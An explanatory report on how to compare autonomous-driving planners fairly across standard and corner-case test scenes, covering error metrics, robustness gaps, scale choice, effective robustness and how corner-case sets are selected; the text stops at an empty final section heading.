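# Comparing driving agents on corner-case and standard test scenes: how to design a fair comparison

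## What the comparison involves: scenes, frames, scores and corner cases

A driving agent, also called a planner, is a program that takes in sensor data from a car, or a description of the scene around it, and outputs a planned path or control commands. Researchers test agents on stretches of recorded or simulated driving. Because most driving is uneventful, many now add a corner-case set, made up of scenes picked because they are rare, hazardous or hard. Developers often cite a good score on such a set as evidence that their agent is robust, meaning that it handles these scenes nearly as well as ordinary ones. To support that claim, they also need the agent's score on a standard set of ordinary scenes, and both scores for whichever agent it supposedly beats.

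The agent in *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a typical output of six predicted displacements, one for each half-second of the next three seconds. Adding them up gives six waypoints on the road ahead. Suppose the car is moving at 8 metres per second. A plan to keep going straight at that speed has waypoints 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 metres ahead. A plan to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, has them at 3.75, 7, 9.75, 12, 13.75 and 15 metres.

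The comparison does not depend on how an agent produces its waypoints. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tests sixteen textbook planning algorithms that run on the perception output of UniAD, a learned agent from 2023. The agents in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) are language models that write the six waypoints as text, so the evaluation also has to count answers that contain no readable path.

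### Scenes and frames

A scene is one continuous stretch of driving, usually seconds to tens of seconds long. Many published scores come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore, that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues presented in *nuScenes* (2019). Expert human drivers drove the cars, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), so every scene includes a human path to compare with an agent's plan.

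A frame is one moment in a scene at which the evaluator asks the agent for a plan and scores it. nuScenes has an annotated frame every half-second, or about 40 per scene. The official split, which *GenAD* (2024) follows, has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Most published planning scores come from the validation scenes.

Those 150 scenes contain 6,019 frames, but papers report different totals because they leave out different frames. Checking a three-second plan requires six later frames, so Li and colleagues exclude the last six frames of every scene and score the remaining 5,119 (6,019 − 150 × 6), which is the usual figure. Some agents also need earlier images. The agent in *FactorDrive* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2026) uses four successive images, half a second apart, so the first three frames of each scene lack a full history. Leaving those out as well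 would reduce the total to 4,669. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same situation, so none of these totals is the number of independent tests.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the evaluator compares the agent's plan with what the human driver did next, without carrying out the plan. At the next frame of the recording, the agent plans again from the human's position. Even if every plan drifts half a metre to the left, that error doesn't carry over into the agent's next starting position.

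In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the agent's plan, and the agent must then plan from the resulting situation. Bench2Drive, a common example, has 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, with other road users who react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench2Drive's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. An agent that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60 out of 100. If it also runs a red light, it scores 60 × 0.7 = 42.

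Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank agents differently. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents' open-loop errors with their closed-loop driving scores and found a rank correlation of −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with a higher score, but with only seven agents this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score.

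### Displacement error and collision rate

Displacement error, which many papers call L2 error, is the distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded human path. Write $p_{i,k}$ for the planned position in frame $i$ at step $k$, where $k$ runs from 1 to 6 in half-seconds, and $g_{i,k}$ for the position the human driver actually reached. Over $N$ frames, the average error at step $k$ is

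$$e_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_{i,k} - g_{i,k} \rVert .$$

Papers then boil the six values down to one, and they do it in two ways. The endpoint convention, which UniAD uses, averages the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds:

$$L_{\text{end}} = \frac{e_2 + e_4 + e_6}{3}.$$

The other convention comes from the agents ST-P3 and VAD. As *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) explains, it takes the "error at two seconds" to be the average of all errors up to two seconds, and likewise for the other horizons. Averaging the three horizons then gives

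$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{11e_1 + 11e_2 + 5e_3 + 5e_4 + 2e_5 + 2e_6}{36},$$

so the first second, which is the easiest to predict, carries 61% of the weight.

In the earlier example, the human braked and the agent planned to keep driving, so the errors at the six steps are 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9 metres. For this same plan, the endpoint convention gives a score of 4.67 metres and the time-averaged convention gives 2.10 metres. Published scores differ by a similar factor. Li and colleagues report 0.55 metres for their agent under the endpoint convention and 0.28 metres under the time-averaged one. Anyone comparing a standard-set score from one paper with a corner-case score from another first has to check which convention each paper uses.

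Collision rate is the share of planned positions at which the car would overlap another road user. The evaluator places a box the size of the car at the planned waypoint and tests it against the boxes of everything else in the recording, as *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes. With $c_{i,k} = 1$ for an overlap and 0 otherwise, the endpoint version is

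$$\text{CR} = \frac{100\%}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_{i,2} + c_{i,4} + c_{i,6}\right).$$

Li and colleagues give the raw counts behind their overlap rate, which few papers do. Their agent had 1 overlap at one second, 3 at two seconds and 14 at three, so the rate is 18 / (3 × 5,119), or 0.117%. A variant without the paper's main idea had 29 overlaps, or 0.189%. The full agent's rate is more than a third lower, but the difference is only 11 overlaps, which Li and colleagues call too small to resolve statistically (p = 0.14).

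Collision rates also depend on which road users the evaluation code counts. According to *ActiveAD* (2024), UniAD's code checks for overlap with vehicles only, while the ST-P3 and VAD code includes pedestrians, so identical plans can get different rates. These checks also treat collisions at all speeds the same. Some closed-loop tests improve on this by accounting for impact speed. NeuroNCAP, which *PrismAD* (2026) uses, gives full marks for avoiding a crash and partial marks for reducing the impact speed.

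### Rare, hard and dangerous

"Corner case", "edge case" and "long tail" have no settled meanings. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, report one distinction in which an edge case pushes a single parameter to an extreme, such as very low visibility, and a corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. They survey both together because the literature uses the terms interchangeably. "Long tail" refers to the many kinds of things that each occur rarely. Caesar and colleagues apply the term to object classes, since the most common class in nuScenes has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, apply it to whole scenarios, including accidents, road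 closures, bad weather and night driving, although night driving is common.

Definitions also differ on what makes a scene a corner case. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, look for unusual situations that could become critical. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses the term "critical scenario" instead and ties it to a potential risk of harm. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an observation that has almost no probability under the agent's training data. By this definition, a scene can be a corner case for one agent and not for another, and it stops being one once the developer adds it to the training set. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that an earlier taxonomy lists the traffic jam as an anomaly,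 although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell work only in traffic jams.

Distinguishing three properties of a scene removes much of this confusion. A scene can be rare on the road, hard for the agent, or dangerous if the agent mishandles it, and it can have any one of these properties without the others.

Rahmani and colleagues use the example of an odd object far from the drivable area to show that an anomaly need not be an edge case. A camel in a field, well away from the road, is a similar example. Few drivers ever pass one, but the right plan is to drive on, and an agent that fails to recognise the animal will do so anyway.

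Whether a scene is hard depends on the score used. Cars at the head of a queue set off from green lights all day, and starting a second late harms nobody, yet this scene is hard by displacement error. Suppose the human sets off at once at 2 metres per second squared, and the agent plans to set off one second later, accelerating at the same rate. After three seconds, the human has travelled 9 metres and the plan puts the agent at 4, an error of 5 metres.

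A scene can be dangerous even when it is common and easy to drive. On a two-lane country road with a lorry coming the other way, the agent only has to stay in lane, but swerving two metres would kill people. Schmidt and colleagues separate danger from novelty in their table of scenario types. They call a scenario "risky" if the training data covers it but it can still end in a collision, and "novel" if it is absent from training but carries no extra collision risk.

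A corner-case set usually mixes rare, dangerous and difficult scenes in proportions that nobody has measured, and so does the supposedly ordinary data. Caesar and colleagues picked the 1,000 nuScenes scenes by hand for being "interesting", and their criteria list rare object classes, potentially dangerous traffic situations and situations that may be difficult for an automated vehicle as separate items. Even so, Wagner and colleagues estimate that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes. Whether nuScenes counts as standard or difficult depends on what it is compared with.

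### The two-by-two table

The comparison rests on four numbers, from two agents on two sets.

| | Standard set | Corner-case set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $S_A$ | $C_A$ | $C_A - S_A$ |
| Agent B | $S_B$ | $C_B$ | $C_B - S_B$ |

An agent's gap is its score on the corner-case set minus its score on the standard set, $C - S$. A claim that one agent is more robust than the other is a claim about the difference between their gaps, $(C_A - S_A) - (C_B - S_B)$. If the score is an error, a negative difference favours A.

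Suppose a paper reports only the corner-case results, with a displacement error of 1.0 metre for agent A and 1.5 metres for agent B. Any of the three invented standard-set results below would be compatible with that report.

| | A, standard | B, standard | A's gap | B's gap | Difference of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
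| Case 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |

In case 1, A is simply the better agent everywhere, by half a metre on both sets, and corner cases cost both agents the same. In case 2, A is the worse agent on ordinary roads and loses far less when things get difficult, which is what people normally mean by robust. In case 3, corner cases hurt A more than B, and A still comes out ahead because it started so far in front. The corner-case column is identical in all three. (Case 1 also hides a choice of scale. Counted in metres the agents lose equally, but A's error doubles while B's grows by half.)

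A corner-case score on its own is also ambiguous because B's 1.5 metres might come from a weak agent or from a hard set of scenes. If B scores 1.4 on the standard set, the corner cases make little difference and B is poor on both sets. If B scores 0.5, the corner-case scenes account for the extra metre, but B may be fragile or those scenes may add a metre to any agent's score. Only testing another agent on the same scenes can help separate these explanations. If A's score rises by 0.2 metres where B's rises by 1.0, most of B's increase was avoidable.

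Real results raise the same problem. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into nuScenes images and measured how often a planned path ran into the hazard region. The rate was between 78% and 92% for seven agents. A reader cannot tell from those rates alone whether the agents ignore hazards or whether almost any agent would fail in the edited scenes.

Filling in the missing column from another paper can mislead. On nuScenes, the table in Huang and colleagues gives UniAD an average error of 0.69 metres and AutoVLA, an agent built on a vision-language model, 0.40 metres. On the long-tail scenarios of Wagner and colleagues, UniAD averages 10.90 metres and AutoVLA 22.12. AutoVLA's gap between the two sets is about twice UniAD's. A few very bad plans account for much of this difference, so it is weak evidence that AutoVLA is far less robust. The median errors on the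 long-tail set are close, at 6.79 metres for UniAD and 7.92 for AutoVLA. The two sets also differ in much more than how unusual their events are. The drives behind nuScenes averaged 16 km/h, while some of the long-tail scenarios involve overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A car covers about 13 metres in three seconds at the lower speed and 83 at the higher, so speed alone may explain part of each gap.

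## State the claim before choosing the scenes

"Agent A is robust" can mean several things, and scenes suitable for testing one meaning may be useless for testing another. The table below separates four possible claims. $S$ and $C$ are the shares of standard and corner-case scenes in which an agent fails, so lower is better.

| Claim | Quantity | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B on corner cases | $C_A - C_B$ | Both agents on the corner-case set |
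| A is more robust than B | $(C_A - S_A) - (C_B - S_B)$ | Both agents on both sets |
| The hazard itself causes A's failures | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i^{+} - y_i^{-})$ | A on the same $n$ scenes with and without the hazard |
| A is good enough | $C_A$ compared with a limit $t$ | A alone, on scenes the limit applies to |

In the third row, $y_i^{+}$ is 1 if A fails in scene $i$ with the hazard present and 0 otherwise, and $y_i^{-}$ is defined the same way for the scene without the hazard.

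The first two claims can favour different agents. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair has a familiar scenario, and the other changes something about it in the same place, for example by putting an animal where a pedestrian would be. TF++'s success rate falls from 78.5% on the familiar routes to 61.1% on the changed ones, and HiP-AD's falls from 70.7% to 56.7%. TF++ is therefore the better choice for driving the changed routes. But HiP-AD lost 14.0 points and TF++ lost 17.4, so HiP-AD is the more robust of the two, if a confidence interval that allows for the small number of routes still shows a difference.

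Testing the claim about causes requires running the same scene with and without the hazard, because two separate sets of scenes differ in other ways too. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often when another road user in the scene became an attacker, and almost all the extra failures were collisions with that attacker. Paired routes measure only the effect of what differs between them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues swap a pedestrian for an animal, both routes contain a hazard, so the drop in performance measures the effect of unfamiliarity.

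Whether an agent is good enough doesn't depend on how it compares with another agent. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports 130,000 simulations for each of two planners, with failure rates of 0.846 and 2.231 per 10,000, which correspond to 11 and 29 failures. Suppose the limit were 1 in 10,000. The better planner's observed rate is below that limit, but 11 failures in 130,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 in 10,000 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The results therefore don't show that this planner meets the limit, even though it clearly beats the other one.

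### Points, ratios and log-odds

Of the four claims, the one about relative robustness is more complicated because the answer can depend on whether the increase in failures is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose agent A fails on 1% of standard scenes and 10% of corner-case scenes, and agent B on 4% and 16%. A's failure rate rises less than B's in percentage points (9 versus 12) but more as a ratio (10 times versus 4 times).

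| | Standard | Corner case | Change in points | Failures multiply by | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 10% | +9 | 10 | +2.40 |
| Agent B | 4% | 16% | +12 | 4 | +1.52 |

In percentage points, A has the smaller gap. As a ratio, B does. The last column uses the log-odds of failure,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which goes from −4.60 to −2.20 for A and from −3.18 to −1.66 for B, so B again comes out as more robust.

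Ratio comparisons can also change depending on whether you count failures or successes. Counted in successes, A falls from 99% to 90%, a relative loss of 9.1%, and B falls from 96% to 84%, a relative loss of 12.5%. Now A looks more robust on the same data. Log-odds don't have this problem, since swapping success for failure only flips the sign.

Which scale is right depends on what the number is for:

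- Points are right when every extra failure costs the same. If 1,000 ordinary scenes turned into corner cases, A would have 90 more failures and B 120. Points are also the natural scale for anything that will later be added up into a risk on the road.
- The ratio of failures is right when the question is how badly a standard test understates the problem. Someone who had seen only A's standard result would be wrong by a factor of 10.
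- Log-odds suit comparisons across agents whose failure rates differ widely, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100% and log-odds stretch out the ends. They are hard to explain to anyone who has to act on the result, though.

Published results often give an agent's loss as a percentage of its starting score, which can't be converted into points without knowing that score. *Shift & Drift* (2026), for instance, describes the agent CaRL as losing at most 8% under strong disturbances to its controls. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that success rates fell by 22.8% on average across seven learned agents. The average fall in points is 15.0. The two measures can also rank agents differently. UniAD loses fewer points than TF++ (8.7 against 17.4) but a larger share of its successes (24.0% against 22.2%).

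The choice of scale doesn't affect which agent lost more in two situations. The first is a tie on the standard set, where the agent that does worse on the corner cases has lost more on any scale that keeps scores in order. The second is a crossover, where one agent is ahead on the standard set and behind on the corner cases. In *Fail2Drive*, PlanT 2.0 goes from 85.0% to 58.0% while TF++ goes from 78.5% to 61.1%, so PlanT 2.0 has lost more in points, ratios and log-odds. Sampling error can still produce a false crossover. When one agent is ahead on both sets, as A is in the invented example above, the scale can decide the result. A sensible rule is to name the scale before running the test and report all four rates anyway.

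### Floors and ceilings

An agent that scores poorly on standard scenes can look robust because its score has little room to fall. TCP, a simple camera-based agent, has the lowest driving score in *Fail2Drive* on the familiar routes, 24.7 out of 100. It scores 24.5 on the changed routes, a loss of 0.8%, which is the smallest relative loss of any agent tested. Even the rule-based expert that the benchmark's developers wrote to solve these scenarios loses 1.7%. But TCP's success rate falls from 39.1% to 31.4%, a real decline that the driving score barely reflects.

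*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with programs that predict where road users will go. Its baseline ignores the map and all other traffic. In one test, a shift in the data raises the baseline's error at the end of the predicted path from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, or 12%. The error of AutoBot, a proper predictor, rises from 2.6 to 3.3 metres, or 27%. By ratio the baseline is more robust, although its error under the shift is nearly four times AutoBot's. The paper therefore reports both how much a predictor improves on the baseline and how well it keeps up its own performance under the shift. These two scores rank the predictors in nearly opposite orders.

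If the standard scenes are so easy that every agent gets nearly full marks, they hide real differences in ordinary driving, and the difference of gaps becomes little more than the difference on the corner cases. Ratios and log-odds also become unstable near 100%. In *Fail2Drive*, the rule-based expert's success rate drops from 97.0% to 95.3%, while that of Orion, an agent built around a language model, drops from 52.0% to 46.0%. The expert's drop is about twice as large in log-odds (0.47 against 0.24). But over three runs of each of 100 routes, its failures rose only from 9 to 14, and five extra failures are weak evidence that it is fragile.

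### How rankings change between Val14 and interPlan

The best-documented comparison of ordinary and difficult scenes for planners uses two sets from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on recorded drives. The ordinary set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, with up to 100 of each type, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues made the difficult set, interPlan, by adding obstacles, road users or new destinations to nuPlan scenarios, as they describe in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). This set has only 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked car, overtaking through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic.

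Both sets give scores out of 100, with higher being better. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SAH-Drive*, list results on both for eleven planners, including these seven:

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STR2 | 93 | 46 | −47 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | −50 |
| Diffusion-ES | 92 | 57 | −35 |
| SAH-Drive | 90 | 64 | −26 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 24 | −59 |
| Pluto | 78 | 48 | −30 |
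| Urban Driver | 50 | 4 | −46 |

STR2, a large learned planner, leads on Val14 but barely beats the rule-based PDM-Closed on interPlan. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of long-tail scenarios in nuPlan, on which STR2 was trained. They may well be right, but the two planners' scores are weak evidence for any conclusion. STR2's 4-point lead on interPlan's 80 scenarios is equivalent to about three scenarios going from zero to full marks. Its one-point lead on Val14 is also uncertain, because *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of STR2 at 92.12, the same score as PDM-Closed.

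More than half of PDM-Closed's interPlan score of 42 comes from lane-change scenarios, although it follows the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes. Hallgarten and colleagues found that it never reached the goal lane in these scenarios, yet it scored 62 on each of the three types because the score gives credit for comfort and safety along the way. If those three types had counted as zero, its interPlan score would have been about 19.

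Other reversals in the table are much larger. Diffusion Planner is 5 points ahead of Pluto on Val14 but 24 behind on interPlan, and no change of scale can undo that reversal. SAH-Drive trails STR2 by 3 points on Val14 and leads it by 18 on interPlan. The floor effect appears again with Urban Driver, which loses fewer points than PDM-Closed only because it started with just 50.

The clearest result comes from comparing PDM-Closed with RAD, an extension by Ghosh and colleagues that can change lanes and look for a new route at every step. On Val14, PDM-Closed scores 92.12 and RAD 92.31. On interPlan, they score 42 and 72. PDM-Closed's score therefore drops about 30 points more than RAD's between the two benchmarks, which suggests that much of its drop comes from lacking a few abilities that Val14 hardly tests. Val14 may also fail to separate the planners because both are close to its practical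 ceiling, since a replay of the human driver's own path scores only 93.68.

That ceiling can differ between sets. On Test14-Hard, another set of difficult nuPlan scenes, the replayed human path scores 85.96, which is 7.7 points less than on Val14. RAD loses 11.8 points between the same two sets, but it would be a mistake to read all of that loss as fragility, because the human path loses most of that amount under the same scoring rules. The human score cancels out when one planner's gap is subtracted from another's, but it matters a great deal for interpreting either gap alone.

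Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even under the same benchmark name. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a version of interPlan with 335 scenarios instead of 80. Scores also depend on the simulated traffic. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-driven traffic with a different simulation, rule-based planners lost points and learned planners gained. If the traffic model changes along with the scenes, the score gap between standard and corner-case scenes reflects both changes.

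Rankings can also flip between sets that don't divide into ordinary and difficult scenes. In CARLA, *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) reports scores of 97.5 for TF++ and 82.2 for CaRL on the 42Routes route set, but 4.6 for TF++ and 80.0 for CaRL on Longest6. A changed ranking therefore shows that the sets differ in some way that affects the agents' performance, but further work is needed to show that the difference is the corner cases.

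### Effective robustness

Subtracting the standard score assumes that an agent 10 points better on ordinary scenes should also be 10 points better on corner cases. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to check this kind of assumption, starting with two hypothetical classifiers. One falls from 80% accuracy on a standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted set, but its higher standard accuracy may be enough to explain that.

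To find out what to expect, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinary models, plotted standard against shifted accuracy on log-odds axes, and fitted a straight line. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of agent A is

$$\rho_A = C_A - \beta(S_A),$$

where $C$ and $S$ are now success rates, so higher is better. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop.

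Suppose, for simplicity, that the line is straight in ordinary percentages, with slope $b$. Then for two agents

$$\rho_A - \rho_B = (C_A - C_B) - b\,(S_A - S_B).$$

With $b = 1$ this is the difference of gaps, and with $b = 0$ it is the plain difference on the corner-case set. Fitting the line lets us estimate $b$ instead of guessing it.

On four test sets collected differently from the original, standard accuracy explained between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation in shifted accuracy among the ordinary models. Most training methods designed for robustness raised models little or not at all above the line. Some models trained on far more data were 1 or 2 points above it. Taori and colleagues also warn that a model can rise above the line while getting worse on both sets. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images averaged 6.7 points above the line on one video test, but those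 in one common family were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than versions without that training. Reports of effective robustness should therefore include the raw corner-case score.

The method needs many agents with no special claim to robustness, spread over a wide range of standard scores and tested on the same two sets. It also needs a linear relation between the two scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong linear relation on many image datasets but a weaker one on some artificial corruptions and on a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports nearly the reverse relation for models that had memorised noisy data, with higher standard accuracy going with lower shifted accuracy. The line also bends if images were chosen for the shifted set because one model got them wrong, as Taori and colleagues found with one such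 set.

Differences in training data are a particular concern in driving because developers train on data from different fleets and cities. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that two standard test sets, each matching one group of models' training data, can lead to contradictory conclusions about which group is more robust. It proposes predicting a model's score on the shifted test set from its scores on both standard sets. A good result on one shifted set also may not hold on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found no consistent relation between language models' scores on different shifted sets after removing the influence of standard performance.

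Nobody appears to have published a line of this kind for driving agents on standard and corner-case scenes. Navarro and colleagues come closest, but they study prediction and use fixed reference models instead of a fitted line. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between eight agents' results on Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans on safety and progress without full closed-loop driving. However, that correlation compares two ways of testing and provides little evidence about corner cases.

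A crude least-squares fit of interPlan scores to Val14 scores, using the eleven planners that Fan and colleagues list, has a slope of 1.19 and explains 64% of the variation. Scores typically fall about 12 points from the line. Without Urban Driver, the one very weak planner, the fit explains only 51%. SAH-Drive is 17 points above the line, which suggests that it may be unusually robust, but its own scores were used to fit the line, and GameFormer is 18 points below. STR2 and PDM-Closed are only 4 and 7 points below, so on this evidence neither is unusually fragile for a planner with its Val14 score.

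## Choose the corner-case scenes

The way developers pick corner-case scenes affects the size of the gap between standard and corner-case scores, and it can put one agent at a disadvantage. Developers may pick scenes by hand because they look difficult, set thresholds on recorded motion, search for unusual objects or conditions, select scenes that are rare in a large body of driving data, or run a planner and keep the scenes it fails.

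### Picking by hand

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) is a fairly careful example of picking scenes by hand. It compares two planners in simulated scenes where another road user behaves aggressively. Before evaluating either planner, the researchers fixed criteria for the starting scenes, such as a car just ahead in the same lane. They then chose 25 scenes by eye from Val14, the ordinary nuPlan set, but write that they can't fully rule out an unintentional selection bias.

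Most of the chosen scenes came from two of Val14's fourteen types, following a lead car and driving at high speed. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), these types have only 15 and 99 scenarios in Val14. The result may hold for car-following and fast driving, but it provides little evidence about turns or pedestrians.

Fixing the criteria first matters because people who pick scenes often know how the agents behave. A developer who has watched a rival agent fail at roundabouts may choose more roundabouts without meaning to. The risk is lower still if someone who hasn't seen any results picks the scenes.

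### Thresholds on recorded motion

A threshold on speed or acceleration is easy to apply and repeat. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used such thresholds to pick LT-nuScenes from the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, based only on the recorded motion of the human-driven car and not on any model's predictions.

Their rule treats the car as stationary below 0.5 metres per second, and as accelerating or braking when its speed changes at more than 0.5 metres per second squared. A frame qualifies if the next six seconds contain a stop, a restart, a switch between accelerating and braking, or a change of speed that lasts at least one second. The rule excludes turns and lane changes. A scene stays in the set only if its qualifying frames together include stopping, restarting, sustained acceleration and sustained braking, with some changes starting early in the six seconds,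 some midway and some late. The sixteen scenes that pass contain 642 frames, of which 189 count towards the score.

No agent took part in the selection, so none could gain or lose from a lucky run. But the rule may still suit StableDrive, because Liu and colleagues designed that agent to handle changes of speed, which the selected scenes test. The threshold is also low. The gentle braking in this report's opening example was four times the threshold, and an ordinary stop at a traffic light would qualify.

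The table compares StableDrive with MomAD, an earlier agent that Liu and colleagues retrained for this comparison. The figures are averages over horizons of one to six seconds.

| | Distance error, all validation scenes | Distance error, LT-nuScenes | Collision rate, all validation scenes | Collision rate, LT-nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 1.26 m | 1.37 m | 0.85% | 3.08% |
| StableDrive | 1.20 m | 1.32 m | 0.66% | 1.49% |

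Distance error rises by about the same amount for both agents on the selected scenes (0.11 and 0.12 metres), which makes those scenes look barely harder than the rest. The collision rate rises by 2.2 percentage points for MomAD and 0.8 for StableDrive. This favours StableDrive, but the result comes from 16 scenes, and one awkward junction could account for many of the collisions.

### nuScenes-corner, worked through

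*Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects scenes using motion thresholds and time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. The resulting set, nuScenes-corner, tests programs that predict where a target vehicle will go, which is a different task from planning. Selecting scenes raises the same problems for both tasks, and the paper includes enough numbers to examine them.

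Each predictor proposes five paths, and only the best one counts. With $\hat{y}_{i,g}^{t}$ for the position at step $t$ on proposed path $g$ in sample $i$, and $y_i^t$ for the true position, the error is

$$\text{minADE}_5 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{g=1,\dots,5}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_{i,g}^{t} - y_i^t \rVert .$$

Liao and colleagues first kept the cases with a time to collision below two seconds, which they call high-risk. From these they selected 3,392 samples in four classes:

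- Turning has 1,120 samples. The target vehicle's yaw angle must exceed 0.3 radians (17 degrees), and above 0.7 radians (40 degrees) the sample counts as a U-turn. An ordinary right-angle turn could therefore pass as a U-turn.
- Congestion has 984 samples, with more than 35 vehicles or more than 50 pedestrians nearby.
- Abrupt braking has 832 samples and sudden acceleration has 456. In both, the change of speed must exceed a limit, but the dataset's description gives no number for either limit. The average accelerations are −1.96 and 3.57 metres per second squared.

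The table gives the errors in metres for the authors' own model, WM-MoE, and for two earlier predictors, LAformer and PGP.

| | Samples | Average speed | WM-MoE | LAformer | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 1,120 | 12.6 km/h | 1.38 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| Congestion | 984 | 8.6 km/h | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Braking | 832 | 10.4 km/h | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Acceleration | 456 | 34.8 km/h | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
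| Weighted mean | 3,392 | | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| Standard nuScenes test | | | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.30 |

The weighted mean counts each class in proportion to its samples. For WM-MoE it is

$$\frac{1120(1.38) + 984(1.03) + 832(1.05) + 456(1.03)}{3392} = 1.15 .$$

By this score, the corner cases are no harder than nuScenes overall for WM-MoE, but they are harder for LAformer by 0.14 metres and for PGP by 0.07 metres. The extra difficulty comes entirely from the turning class. Without it, the weighted means are 1.04 for WM-MoE, 1.16 for LAformer and 1.20 for PGP, so all three predictors do better on the remaining corner cases than on nuScenes overall.

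The difference of gaps between WM-MoE and LAformer is −0.16 metres, which supports the claim that WM-MoE is more robust. However, a weak predictor can also have a gap near zero. AgentFormer, which is much weaker, goes from 1.86 metres on nuScenes to a weighted mean of 1.82 metres on the corner cases.

Slow traffic explains part of this pattern, because a slow car cannot move far from its predicted position. Suppose a predictor gets the direction right and the speed wrong by 20%. Its error, averaged over half-second steps up to three seconds, is $0.2 \times v \times 1.75$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. That is 0.8 metres at the average speed of the congestion class and 3.4 metres, about four times as much, at the average speed of the acceleration class.

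The acceleration class has a small error even though its cars move much faster than the 16 km/h average of the drives behind nuScenes, so low speed cannot explain it. Perhaps cars that accelerate hard mostly go straight, which makes one of five proposed paths likely to fit. Errors are large for turning cars, even though they move slowly, probably because a predictor that misjudges a turn gets the direction wrong as well as the speed.

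The time-to-collision threshold also selects a lot of routine driving. For example, a car approaching a stopped queue at a red light at 8.6 km/h has a time to collision of 1.7 seconds when it is four metres from the car in front.

The set may also include scenes the predictors saw in training. Liao and colleagues analysed time to collision "across all scenes" of nuScenes, and they do not mention separate training and test parts when they describe nuScenes-corner. If the samples were spread evenly over nuScenes, about 70% would come from its training scenes, and a predictor that had memorised those scenes would look robust. Publishing the sample identifiers would let readers check which samples come from training scenes.

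### Unusual objects, conditions and rarity

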